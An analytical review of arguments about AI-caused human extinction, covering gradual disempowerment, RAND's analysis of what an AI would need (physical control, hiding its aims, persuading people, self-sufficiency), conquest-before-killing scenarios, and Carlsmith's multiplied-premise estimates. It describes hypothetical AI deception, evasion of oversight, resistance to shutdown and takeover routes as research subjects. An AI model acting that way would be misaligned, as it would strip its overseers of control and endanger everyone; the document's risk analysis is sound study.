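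The fourth link has a clear historical counterpart in the Moscow coup of August 1991, when members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within days. A government with automated forces would not depend on soldiers who could refuse orders. But its leaders might not control those forces either. Christiano imagines generals who give an order and find that the machines do not carry it out.

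*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contains a shorter chain, in which AI comes into wide use, displaces workers and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. It leaves out the most obvious way to prevent this, which is for the state to give the unemployed money. Defending the longer chain at least requires explaining why a government would stop paying them.

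### Failures that compound

Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that keep working but stop serving people, while in the other main version of the slow scenario the institutions break down. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes this "accumulative" risk from a "decisive" one, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence ends or cripples civilisation. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

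Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos have ruined public debate, governments watch everyone, and household devices are easy to hack. None of this is fatal, but then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents, and already unstable financial markets crash. People riot and no longer trust anyone enough to cooperate on repairs. Governments busy with their own crises fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

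Whether damage accumulates like this depends on repair as much as on damage. Suppose that disruptions cost a society 5 points a year out of 100 points of resilience, and that each year it repairs a fifth of what it has lost. The loss levels off where repair equals damage:

loss = yearly damage / repair rate = 5 / 0.2 = 25 points

If society repairs only a twentieth of the loss each year, the loss approaches 100. Kasirzadeh says that society's capacity to correct itself shrinks as disruptions add up, which would lower the repair rate. But nobody has measured either number, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that it is unclear which signals would show that a threshold was near.

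She also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread but not to expect it to be permanent, since world output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 and passed its earlier level the following year.

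Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) avoid this difficulty by making a more modest claim. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* treats AI that exists or is already under development as a risk factor, meaning something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves us less able to respond, even if it could not destroy humanity by itself. War between great powers is the standard example, because it could lead governments to use nuclear or biological weapons. They argue that competition over AI could make such a war more likely, and that AI also shifts power from citizens to states through surveillance, and from states to technology companies. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, for example, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site until the two sides reached a deal.

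The size of such an effect is easy to write down. If AI raises the probability of a great-power war by Δ, it raises the probability of extinction by

Δ × [P(extinction | war) − P(extinction | no war)]

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI makes the war 5 percentage points more likely, and that the chance of extinction is 1 per cent with the war and 0.1 per cent without it. AI then adds 0.045 percentage points to the chance of extinction. This is the slow scenario closest to present systems, but the danger it adds can't exceed the danger of whatever it makes worse, and nuclear weapons or a pathogen would cause the deaths.

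### Adapting and refusing

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both describe a society that slides towards catastrophe almost without opposition, through feedback loops that only make matters worse. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them and organise, and that different countries respond differently. The European Union, with its tradition of protecting workers, might absorb job losses better than the United States. Jedlička even expects that fear of advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives and change its course, which he calls a "social singularity".

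His historical examples are less encouraging than they first appear. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, but the government sent in troops and hanged some of them, and the machines stayed in use. The farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots, which began in 1830, did better. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé thought them the most effective machine-breakers of the century, because the machines were slow to return. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on the use of AI after a 148-day strike. But the studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that strikes will lose their power once employers don't need the strikers. Refusal is therefore most likely to work early, when the losses are still small and fewer people have a reason to refuse.

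Kulveit and colleagues support limits on how much institutions may hand over to AI, but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs, the more people will try to get round it. A country that holds back alone may also lose ground to one that doesn't. They conclude that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, although they believe people can still intervene.

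*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. They could have AI invest for them, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Power would become concentrated in a few hands, which is bad, but some humans would still have it. The critic finds it hard to see how the American and Chinese leaders and the heads of the AI companies would lose control too, since there are few of them, honest AI advisers could warn them, and they would have strong reasons to cooperate. The critic guesses that all humans losing power, despite AI that does what people intend, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

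David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered the point about ownership in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He recalled that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings once had absolute power and became figureheads. Britain's tax authority still bears His Majesty's name, though the King has no say in what it collects. These are good examples of formal power outlasting real power, but weaker examples of power slipping away unnoticed, since Charles I fought a civil war over royal power and was executed.

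The critic's other main point is that a slow process gives people time to study the problem as it develops and use AI to solve it, so much of the work could wait. This is a good objection to Kulveit and colleagues' claim that the loss would be irreversible, because people could still stop the process before it became irreversible. But it depends on the people who notice the problem still having influence and wanting to use it.

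The critic also tried to build the most convincing version of the scenario, and found it stronger than expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and the AIs that give users an edge over rivals are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. People adopt beliefs that justify using these AIs, such as that an AI's wish to make paperclips is as good as anyone's, or that nobody need care what happens in 20 years. Those who want truthful AI deploy less of it and fall behind. This version explains why people wouldn't act on warnings, which the original argument leaves fairly abstract.

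### The five steps without a hostile system

The gradual scenarios make capability growth easier to accept because it can happen in small steps and needn't reach superintelligence. But they still require AI to do nearly all human work, including physical work, more cheaply than people can, and they don't show that it will.

In this scenario, the harm comes from incentives rather than from AI systems with harmful aims. Each system may do what its owner asks, but what the owners are competing for leads to harm. Human institutions, such as the tobacco companies, have already been observed behaving this way. The further claim that AI would push the same incentives far enough to disempower everyone has been argued but not observed.

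Deployment and access is the best-supported step. Firms and governments hand over the work themselves, so no system has to escape from a laboratory, though Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades. The next step, failure to stop the system, also changes. Schmidt's question, whether people would notice and turn the computers off, is a much weaker objection when the whole economy runs on them and there is no single machine to turn off. People could notice and still fail to agree on who should give up the benefits first, although they would have years to try to reach an agreement.

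The last step, from disempowerment to extinction, is by far the weakest. Kulveit and colleagues separate relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Only absolute disempowerment leads towards extinction. They suggest that AI-run businesses might outbid people for land and energy, or that markets might stop maintaining the supply chains people need to survive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans would be unlikely to survive long after losing control. In 2024, Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, put the chance of extinction by this general route at 50 per cent, with pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict as possible causes. He thought the last people would most likely die between 2040 and 2050.

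Keeping everyone alive would be cheap in an economy like that. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is three dollars a day. Providing that for everyone in the world would take about 5 per cent of present output at comparable prices, or half a per cent of the output of an economy ten times as large. The share might be higher if machines bid up the cost of land. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the resources needed to keep one "legacy human" might instead simulate perhaps millions of more sympathetic virtual beings, so that keeping the human would come to seem irresponsible. That would be a motive for letting people die, but it depends on a change in moral opinion that nobody has observed.

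People can starve even when food is available. During the Irish famine of the 1840s, merchants kept exporting food while about a million people died, roughly one in eight of the population. Many died because they had no money to buy food. The survivors could emigrate, get relief or grow something else. For humanity to die out, an AI economy would have to take or poison every place where people could still feed themselves, and keep doing so despite their resistance.

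## RAND's study, which works back from extinction to what an AI would need

The scenarios described so far work forward from present-day AI and give the least detail about how people die. In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a think tank best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, started instead from the death of every human and asked what an AI would need to cause it. They didn't ask whether an AI would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

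Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because humans are too numerous, widespread and adaptable. This is a good hypothesis to test because one convincing counterexample would refute it. But "conclusively" sets a high bar. A scenario with a one in ten chance of causing extinction would not meet it, and most people would still want to know about that scenario.

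### Nuclear war, pathogens and the climate

Nine countries together have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched them all, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's report, concludes that there is "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*). This conclusion covers only extinction, and the team took seriously the possibility that an AI could start a nuclear war by deceiving the officials who can order a launch.

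The team was less certain about pathogens. It could not determine whether they present a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out. Vermeer's article goes a little further and calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. In both, the main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them some other way. Isolation protected American Samoa in the 1918 influenza pandemic, when the governor kept infected ships away and nobody there died. In neighbouring Western Samoa, the pandemic killed about a fifth of the population.

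The team came closest to a counterexample with the climate. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone even if AI accelerated it, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. Vermeer estimates that releasing a mass of these gases smaller than a year's plastic production would leave nowhere habitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental, and says less about AI here than in its other scenarios.

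An AI that tried this would have to hide chemical production on an enormous scale. In 2018, scientists reported from air samples that someone was again making a banned ozone-destroying gas, at around 13,000 tonnes a year. Others later traced much of it to eastern China. The release that Vermeer describes would be more than 10,000 times as large. People can therefore already detect a much smaller breach, though this doesn't prove that anyone would catch such an attempt in time.

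The team judged the routes mostly one at a time, which may make extinction look harder to cause than it is. The report acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine several methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, including a natural one.

### Four requirements

According to Vermeer, an AI would need all of the following, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

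- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Three of these requirements match steps in the five-step chain. The objective corresponds to harmful aims, the control to access, and the hiding to failure to stop the system. The ability to run without people is an extra condition, which most extinction scenarios cover only briefly. *AI 2027* is an exception, because its AI waits to kill people until 2030, when robots can run the economy.

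Present systems don't meet all four requirements. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted in September that the latest International AI Safety Report had judged them incapable of causing humans to lose control. To do that, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes halting AI development, because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. A study of whether an AI could cause extinction does not settle how to weigh those benefits against that risk.

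### The last survivors

If a disaster kills a fraction f of N people, N × (1 − f) survive. For a population of 8.2 billion:

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 82 million |
| 99.99 per cent | 820,000 |
| 99.9999 per cent | 8,200 |
| 99.99999999 per cent | about 1 |

Vermeer thinks that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so even 8,200 might be enough.

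The last survivors would also be the hardest to kill, because they would be people who lived far from everyone else, had some warning or happened to be immune. Suppose they form 1,000 separate groups and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Raising the chance for each group to 99.99 per cent raises the chance of destroying them all to about 90 per cent. The weak point of this calculation is the assumption of independence, since a machine that learned how to find one hidden group might use the same method to find the rest.

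Humans have been in the attacker's position. In 1950 Australian scientists released a virus that killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Some rabbits resisted it, milder strains took over, and Australia still has many rabbits. People did get rid of the rats on the island of South Georgia, by dropping poisoned bait from helicopters wherever rats could live. They finished in 2015, then searched the island before declaring it clear in 2018. People were far cleverer than the animals in both cases, but they succeeded on South Georgia because they went after every rat on an island small enough to cover.

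This helps explain why the RAND team concluded that their three routes would not plausibly end in extinction unless someone was seeking it. The conclusion doesn't cover machines that take over the planet's whole surface, as in the Sable story, because the three routes don't include the technology for that.

### Conquest before killing

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, objected in a reply called *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a superintelligence need not limit itself to the three methods RAND's researchers thought of. A reader answered that the obvious way to make this point would be to describe a method RAND had missed, and that the reply didn't offer one.

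The Observatory's other, better objection is that people who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone in their way. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and a country of 9 million surrendered. If an AI gained control of humanity with similarly little killing, it could then kill everyone by any means and over any length of time. It could have people build the weapons under some pretext, or order some of them to kill the others.

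The Dutch example leaves out the German army, which had been fighting in the country for four days, and the threat to bomb Utrecht next. An AI would need some comparable way of making people obey. But the Observatory is right that the order of events matters. Distance and early warning protect people much better against a sudden attack than against a ruler with no rivals and no deadline. RAND's obstacles would mostly disappear if an AI had lasting control. Anyone who proposes this order of events must instead explain how the AI won that control, and why it would kill people who could no longer threaten it.

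### When nobody is left to run the power stations

Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, replies that in something like our present society, everyone's sudden death would probably doom the AI too, because people run the power stations and make the spare parts. The chips in data centres last perhaps five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers, who learned it on the job.

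An AI might work all this out for itself, but its future would then depend on skills it had never used. If it practised first, people could notice, because it is much easier to see whether an AI is running a chip factory than whether it is lying about its aims. This is the most useful part of the argument for anyone who wants a warning sign of hidden aims.

The argument applies only to an AI with long-term aims. An AI without such aims might not act to preserve itself, but it would also have less reason to seize the world's resources. AI Impacts admits that some humans commit murder and then suicide, so a destructive AI that doesn't protect its own future is still possible.

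In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee debate how soon AI could manage without people. Cotra calls AI "self-sufficient" if it could maintain itself and keep growing after every human had died, which includes mining raw materials and making chips. She thinks AI would need to be self-sufficient to cause full extinction, and that it will more likely than not reach self-sufficiency within 10 years. Lee thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance of this within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

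Much of the gap between Cotra and Lee comes from their views on robots. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because their software isn't good enough. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, since they lack a human's sense of touch and break down too often. He once wrote that delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere because they worked so well on a university campus, but six years later they were still not widespread.

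They also disagree about how many robots it would take. If factories made 10,000 fully capable robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made 3 million after a little over eight years and 100 million after a little over 13. Cotra thinks in terms of millions, which fits her forecast. Lee talks about 100 million or a billion, and he doesn't think anyone has built the first fully capable one.

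An AI could get by with some human labour long before that, directing people through cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggests that thousands of people might be enough if robots did most of the work. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because workers would have to be on site to deal with problems such as a jammed machine at a mine in Chile. An AI that relied on human workers might rule the world, but it would have a strong reason to keep them alive.

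In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, the machines build their own economy before they attack. The paper guesses that robots could do this in around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. It also says that this economy would have to be about as large as the existing one and could be hard to hide. Kaveh's complaint about logistics applies fully to the one-year figure.

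A researcher who works on brain-like AI has argued that a far smaller base would be enough. In the researcher's scenario, everyone has died, and one AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann is running on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Each chip and panel the robots scavenge can run another copy of the AI, and the robots can build more robots from spare parts. Solar panels last about 30 years, and chips might last for decades with careful handling. Existing homes and data centres hold huge numbers of chips. The AI could later make its own chips by much simpler methods, which are too slow for a human company but would suit an AI with no competitors.

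A critic objected that the power grid would fail within days, then realised that solar panels would work without it and agreed that the AI could rebuild, though painfully and slowly. Going from two robots to a million takes 19 doublings. If the AI had to finish before the panels wore out after 30 years, each doubling could take about 19 months, which does not sound impossible.

The thought experiment is a good answer to the claim that an AI would doom itself by killing everyone, provided that a human-level AI can run on very little hardware. If controlling each robot took thousands of advanced chips, the AI might run out of scavenged parts before it could make new ones. The example also starts with everyone dead, whereas in RAND's version some people survive the initial disaster. The AI would have to find them while relying on a few machines that a person with a hammer could destroy. Those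 machines might be enough to rebuild from, but they would leave the AI poorly equipped to hunt down the survivors.

### Barriers on the human side

RAND's team listed what the attacker would need. Sienicki and Sienicki's failure-mode analysis of October 2026 also lists what would have to fail on the human side. In a typical sequence, an AI-related hazard has serious effects, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and people cannot then preserve or recover what they need to survive. Each transition needs its own evidence. A test in which a model evades monitoring may support the claim that intervention could fail, but it is not evidence about whether a fishing village would survive the catastrophe.

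Taxonomies usually sort AI risks by cause, such as misuse or misalignment. This analysis adds a clear distinction between preventing a catastrophe and avoiding extinction after one. A society can be bad at one and good at the other. Humanity could also have a future without rebuilding today's institutions or technology, such as central banks or computers. Conversely, people who could no longer have children might live for decades, and anyone claiming that the species was doomed would have to give biological reasons.

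They are less successful when they turn to mathematics. They define a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the difference. They also point out that a growing gap might still be safe and a constant one might already be dangerous, so the formula is of little use. They don't estimate how likely any transition is.

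Treating recovery separately is useful in practice because some protections work whether a disaster starts with a hostile AI, a hostile government or bad luck. For example, Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics.

### Why nobody can run the experiment

Even a careful list of requirements leaves open whether anyone could show scientifically that a full route to extinction works. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine this question using the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would cause human extinction. This hypothesis is a drastic extension of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, as happened with crime figures in England and Wales. They ask what a model would have to contain for us to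 learn anything from it about the usual argument for the hypothesis, and take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

They explain the idea with a rocket. Alice is sure her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob replies that it is pointing at the Moon now, but the Moon will have moved before the rocket gets there. A crude model could help settle their argument, but only if it includes the Moon's motion.

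The argument about AI requires much more. Its premises are that people can't specify their values perfectly, that an AI with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to take the world apart for resources, that humans couldn't survive this if it went far enough, and that a powerful AI would get round any restrictions. A model that tests all these premises can't give the AI two buttons marked "help" and "harm", because the difficulty of defining harm is part of the argument. The AI has to be able to dismantle almost everything in the model, and human extinction has to be a possible result. The AI also needs at least one realistic way round its restrictions, such as manipulating other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restraints or using something its designers didn't know about.

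Existing models fall short in different ways. An AI can crash the boat in a racing game, but the game has no humanity for it to wipe out. The life-simulation game The Sims has people, but they react too rigidly to be worth manipulating. Adding the missing features would make any such model more complicated. For a rigorous result, experts would have to find a strategy for each goal and prove that it was nearly optimal. They can do this for simple problems and some kinds of poker, but not for anything resembling the real world. The models that people can solve are therefore likely to leave out the features that make the argument worrying.

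Nobody should run an experiment to test directly whether an AI would cause extinction unless they are already confident that it wouldn't. Less direct tests usually involve building powerful AI, which adds to the danger if it is real. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk even if it exists.

"Invisible" is too strong a word for the separate parts of the argument, because researchers can study whether systems exploit badly specified goals or tamper with restrictions. Kovarik and colleagues accept that environments too complex for proofs can still be useful for experiments. Their hypothesis also does not specify how much optimisation would be fatal, so proving it true in the limit would not necessarily show whether any machine people will build comes close to that limit.

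For critics who want a demonstrated route before they take extinction seriously, the consequence follows from Bayes' rule. Let D be the fact that nobody has demonstrated a complete route. Then:

P(danger | D) / P(no danger | D) = [P(D | danger) / P(D | no danger)] × [P(danger) / P(no danger)]

If nobody could carry out the demonstration safely, D is almost certain in either case. The ratio in the first bracket on the right is then close to 1, so the missing demonstration should hardly change anyone's mind, and believers can't count it in their favour.

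People can safely demonstrate other parts of the scenario, including much of what RAND's hypothetical AI would need. A chip factory that ran for a year without staff, or a power station that robots repaired on their own, would not threaten anyone by itself, and its owners would have good commercial reasons to announce it. As long as nobody can build either, a critic has evidence that an AI could not yet survive the extinction of the people who maintain it.

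## Carlsmith's argument, and what happens when the steps are multiplied

People can write down each step on a route to extinction and estimate how likely it is, even if nobody can safely demonstrate the whole route. The best-known attempt is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070 and gave each one a probability.

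### Six premises and their product

The premises concern AI agents that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These agents make and carry out plans, and they model the world accurately enough to predict what they could do with power over people.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running total |
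|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such agents at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Agents that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed agents seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
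| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40 per cent, partly because ordinary testing should expose many faulty agents before release. An agent could hide its aims until after release, but he considers that a fairly specific kind of failure. He also gave the fifth premise 40 per cent. A trillion dollars of damage, equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the disempowerment of humanity and might make governments act.

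The first five premises roughly cover capability growth, harmful aims, deployment and the failure to stop the system. Carlsmith lists biological weapons and armed drones among the ways AI might take power, but none of his premises requires everyone to die. An extinction estimate would also need the probability that disempowerment ends in everyone's death, which he doesn't give.

He also warns against relying on the total. When he used low and high figures for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five figures, a change few people would notice in any one of them, raises the total from 5.1 to 12 per cent.

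### Why he raised his estimate

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, explains that his original figures implied more confidence than he had. A total estimate of 5 per cent and a 65 per cent chance of anyone being able to build such agents implied that he was about 92 per cent confident humanity would be fine once they existed. When he imagined facing billions of machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than that.

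So the revision came mainly from comparing his estimates with each other, and little or none of it came from new evidence. This is a reasonable check, but it gives an imagined feeling more weight than six separate judgements. Carlsmith acknowledges that feelings can mislead, as when someone with a phobia of flying becomes more afraid of a crash after boarding. He still trusts his future self more, because his future self will have seen the machines.

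The total would also rise if the early premises came true, even if Carlsmith's other estimates stayed the same. On the original figures, it goes from 5.1 to 7.9 per cent if the first premise comes true, and to 9.9 per cent if the second does as well. The second premise needs much less argument than it did in 2021, because companies are already spending heavily on agents.

Carlsmith points out that there is a limit to how likely such rises can be. Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later, so there can be at most a 1 in x chance that it will grow by a factor of x. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent should see at most a 10 per cent chance of ever raising that estimate to 10 per cent. Sceptics who are waiting for a particular sign, such as a paper in *Nature*, can usefully ask how likely that sign is and what they would believe after seeing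 it.

### Steps that depend on each other

Each figure has to assume that the earlier premises are true. For three steps the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where the bar means "given". Suppose AI turns out to be either hard or easy to control, with even odds. If it is hard, each of three safeguards has a 90 per cent chance of failing, and if it is easy, each has a 10 per cent chance. Each safeguard then fails half the time overall, and someone who treats the failures as independent would multiply three halves and get 12.5 per cent. The right answer is almost three times as high:

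½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 36.5 per cent

The correct factors are 50, 82 and 89 per cent. They increase because the first failure is good evidence that AI is hard to control.

Dependence between steps can also lower the combined probability. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of an enormous AI accident, and that people would lose control of AI in 20 per cent of cases where an accident had served as a warning and 80 per cent of cases where there had been no accident. They would lose control half the time overall, so multiplying the two overall probabilities gives a 25 per cent chance of an accident followed by loss of control. The correct figure is 10 per cent, because only 20 per cent of accidents are followed by loss of control. Carlsmith expects early failures to have some effect of this kind, which is one reason his fourth figure isn't higher.

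### Detailed stories and long lists of stages

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters to estimate the chance of an event in the following year. The first group's event was a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The second group's was a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 per cent and the second's was 0.47 per cent, although every case of invasion and suspension is also a case of suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion made the story easier to believe because it supplied a reason for the suspension.

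A detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* can have the same effect on its readers. If a story contains 20 developments, and each has a 90 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has about a 12 per cent chance of coming true.

Yudkowsky warns of the opposite mistake in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, having listed six stages Trump had to pass and given him a 50 per cent chance at each. After Trump had passed four, those figures implied a 25 per cent chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74 per cent.

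Yudkowsky finds three errors in arguments of this kind. When people imagine that the earlier stages have happened, they don't adjust their estimates for the later ones enough. A Trump who had won four stages, for example, would be a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind. People also overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. And they avoid probabilities near 100 per cent, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Twenty stages at 80 per cent each multiply to about 1 per cent.

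All three errors are real, but Trump's nomination is weak evidence that they are common, because Yudkowsky chose a forecast that had already gone wrong. Yudkowsky had also attacked Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman replied that he had made each figure conditional on the earlier ones, and that he wanted to see how the method had performed in more cases before anyone called it a fallacy.

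People argued about the same thing under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post in which Carlsmith first shared his work. One critic said that 5 per cent meant being 95 per cent confident that no such disaster would happen, which seemed like "an awful lot of confidence". Carlsmith answered that refusing to divide a claim into steps can hide how many things have to happen for it to be true. A forecaster added that good forecasters often divide questions into stages because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, though the longest chain the forecaster remembered using had four steps.

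Carlsmith tried to test himself by compressing the argument into three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again multiply to about 5 per cent. The match is weak evidence, as he admits, because he was already used to his six earlier estimates.

A better test came from Good Judgment, a company that employs "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. They estimated the probability of each of Carlsmith's six premises, and of all six being true. Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) that their overall estimate was 1 per cent, but their figures for the separate premises multiply to only about 0.2 per cent. Some of that gap may arise because these figures are medians, and the product of medians need not equal the median of the products. But Yudkowsky's warning would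 also lead us to expect a fivefold gap like this one.

### More than one route

Carlsmith's figures cover only scenarios in which all his premises are true. He would add a percentage point or two to account for catastrophes that power-seeking AI could cause even if some premises were false. He leaves out catastrophes that don't involve power-seeking AI, such as those in which AI gives the wrong people too much power.

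Suppose, with invented numbers, that three independent routes have a 5, 3 and 2 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98) = 9.7 per cent

Counting only the most likely route would miss almost half the risk. But combining routes can also overstate the risk, a point *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* makes in its title. Twenty independent routes at 5 per cent each give a total of 64 per cent, and a writer can always add more. Often the routes aren't independent. If all 20 require AI far more capable than people, and the chance of that is 30 per cent, the total can't exceed 30 per cent, however many routes there are.

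### Multiplying the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reverse the question and ask how humanity might survive. They give four answers:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
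- Oversight: some AI systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If s₁ to s₄ are the chances that each succeeds once the earlier ones have failed, then

P(destruction) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄)

They apply this to several imaginary people:

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
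|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Has most faith in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Has most faith in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonable and conclude that the risk is at least 5 per cent. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that AI will never become extremely powerful must still be more than 75 per cent sure that alignment or oversight will work to put the risk below 5 per cent. The calculation is correct, and it requires optimists to state what they are relying on.

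Much of their doubt about oversight comes from considering a period of a few thousand years. A system of safeguards with a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in a thousand years. The long period makes their totals hard to compare with Carlsmith's, which stop at 2070. "Destruction" is also broader than extinction, because it includes a drastic fall in population and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

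The reversed method's result also depends on the number of stages. It multiplies the probabilities of four failures, where Carlsmith multiplies those of six premises, and adding a fifth way to survive would lower every estimate of extinction risk. The obvious candidate is that a hostile AI escapes control but can't reach everyone, for the reasons RAND's researchers gave. If that had a 50 per cent chance of saving the species, the moderate optimist's estimate would fall from 6.25 per cent to about 3 per cent.

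In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland nevertheless thinks that Carlsmith's way of dividing the risk makes it look too small. That approach leads readers to ask how humanity could avoid a catastrophe, when he thinks they should ask how humanity could reach a state in which one was extremely unlikely. This is a good point about the long run, since humanity could survive until 2070 and still be in danger afterward, but it matters less for an estimate that explicitly covers only the period up to 2070.

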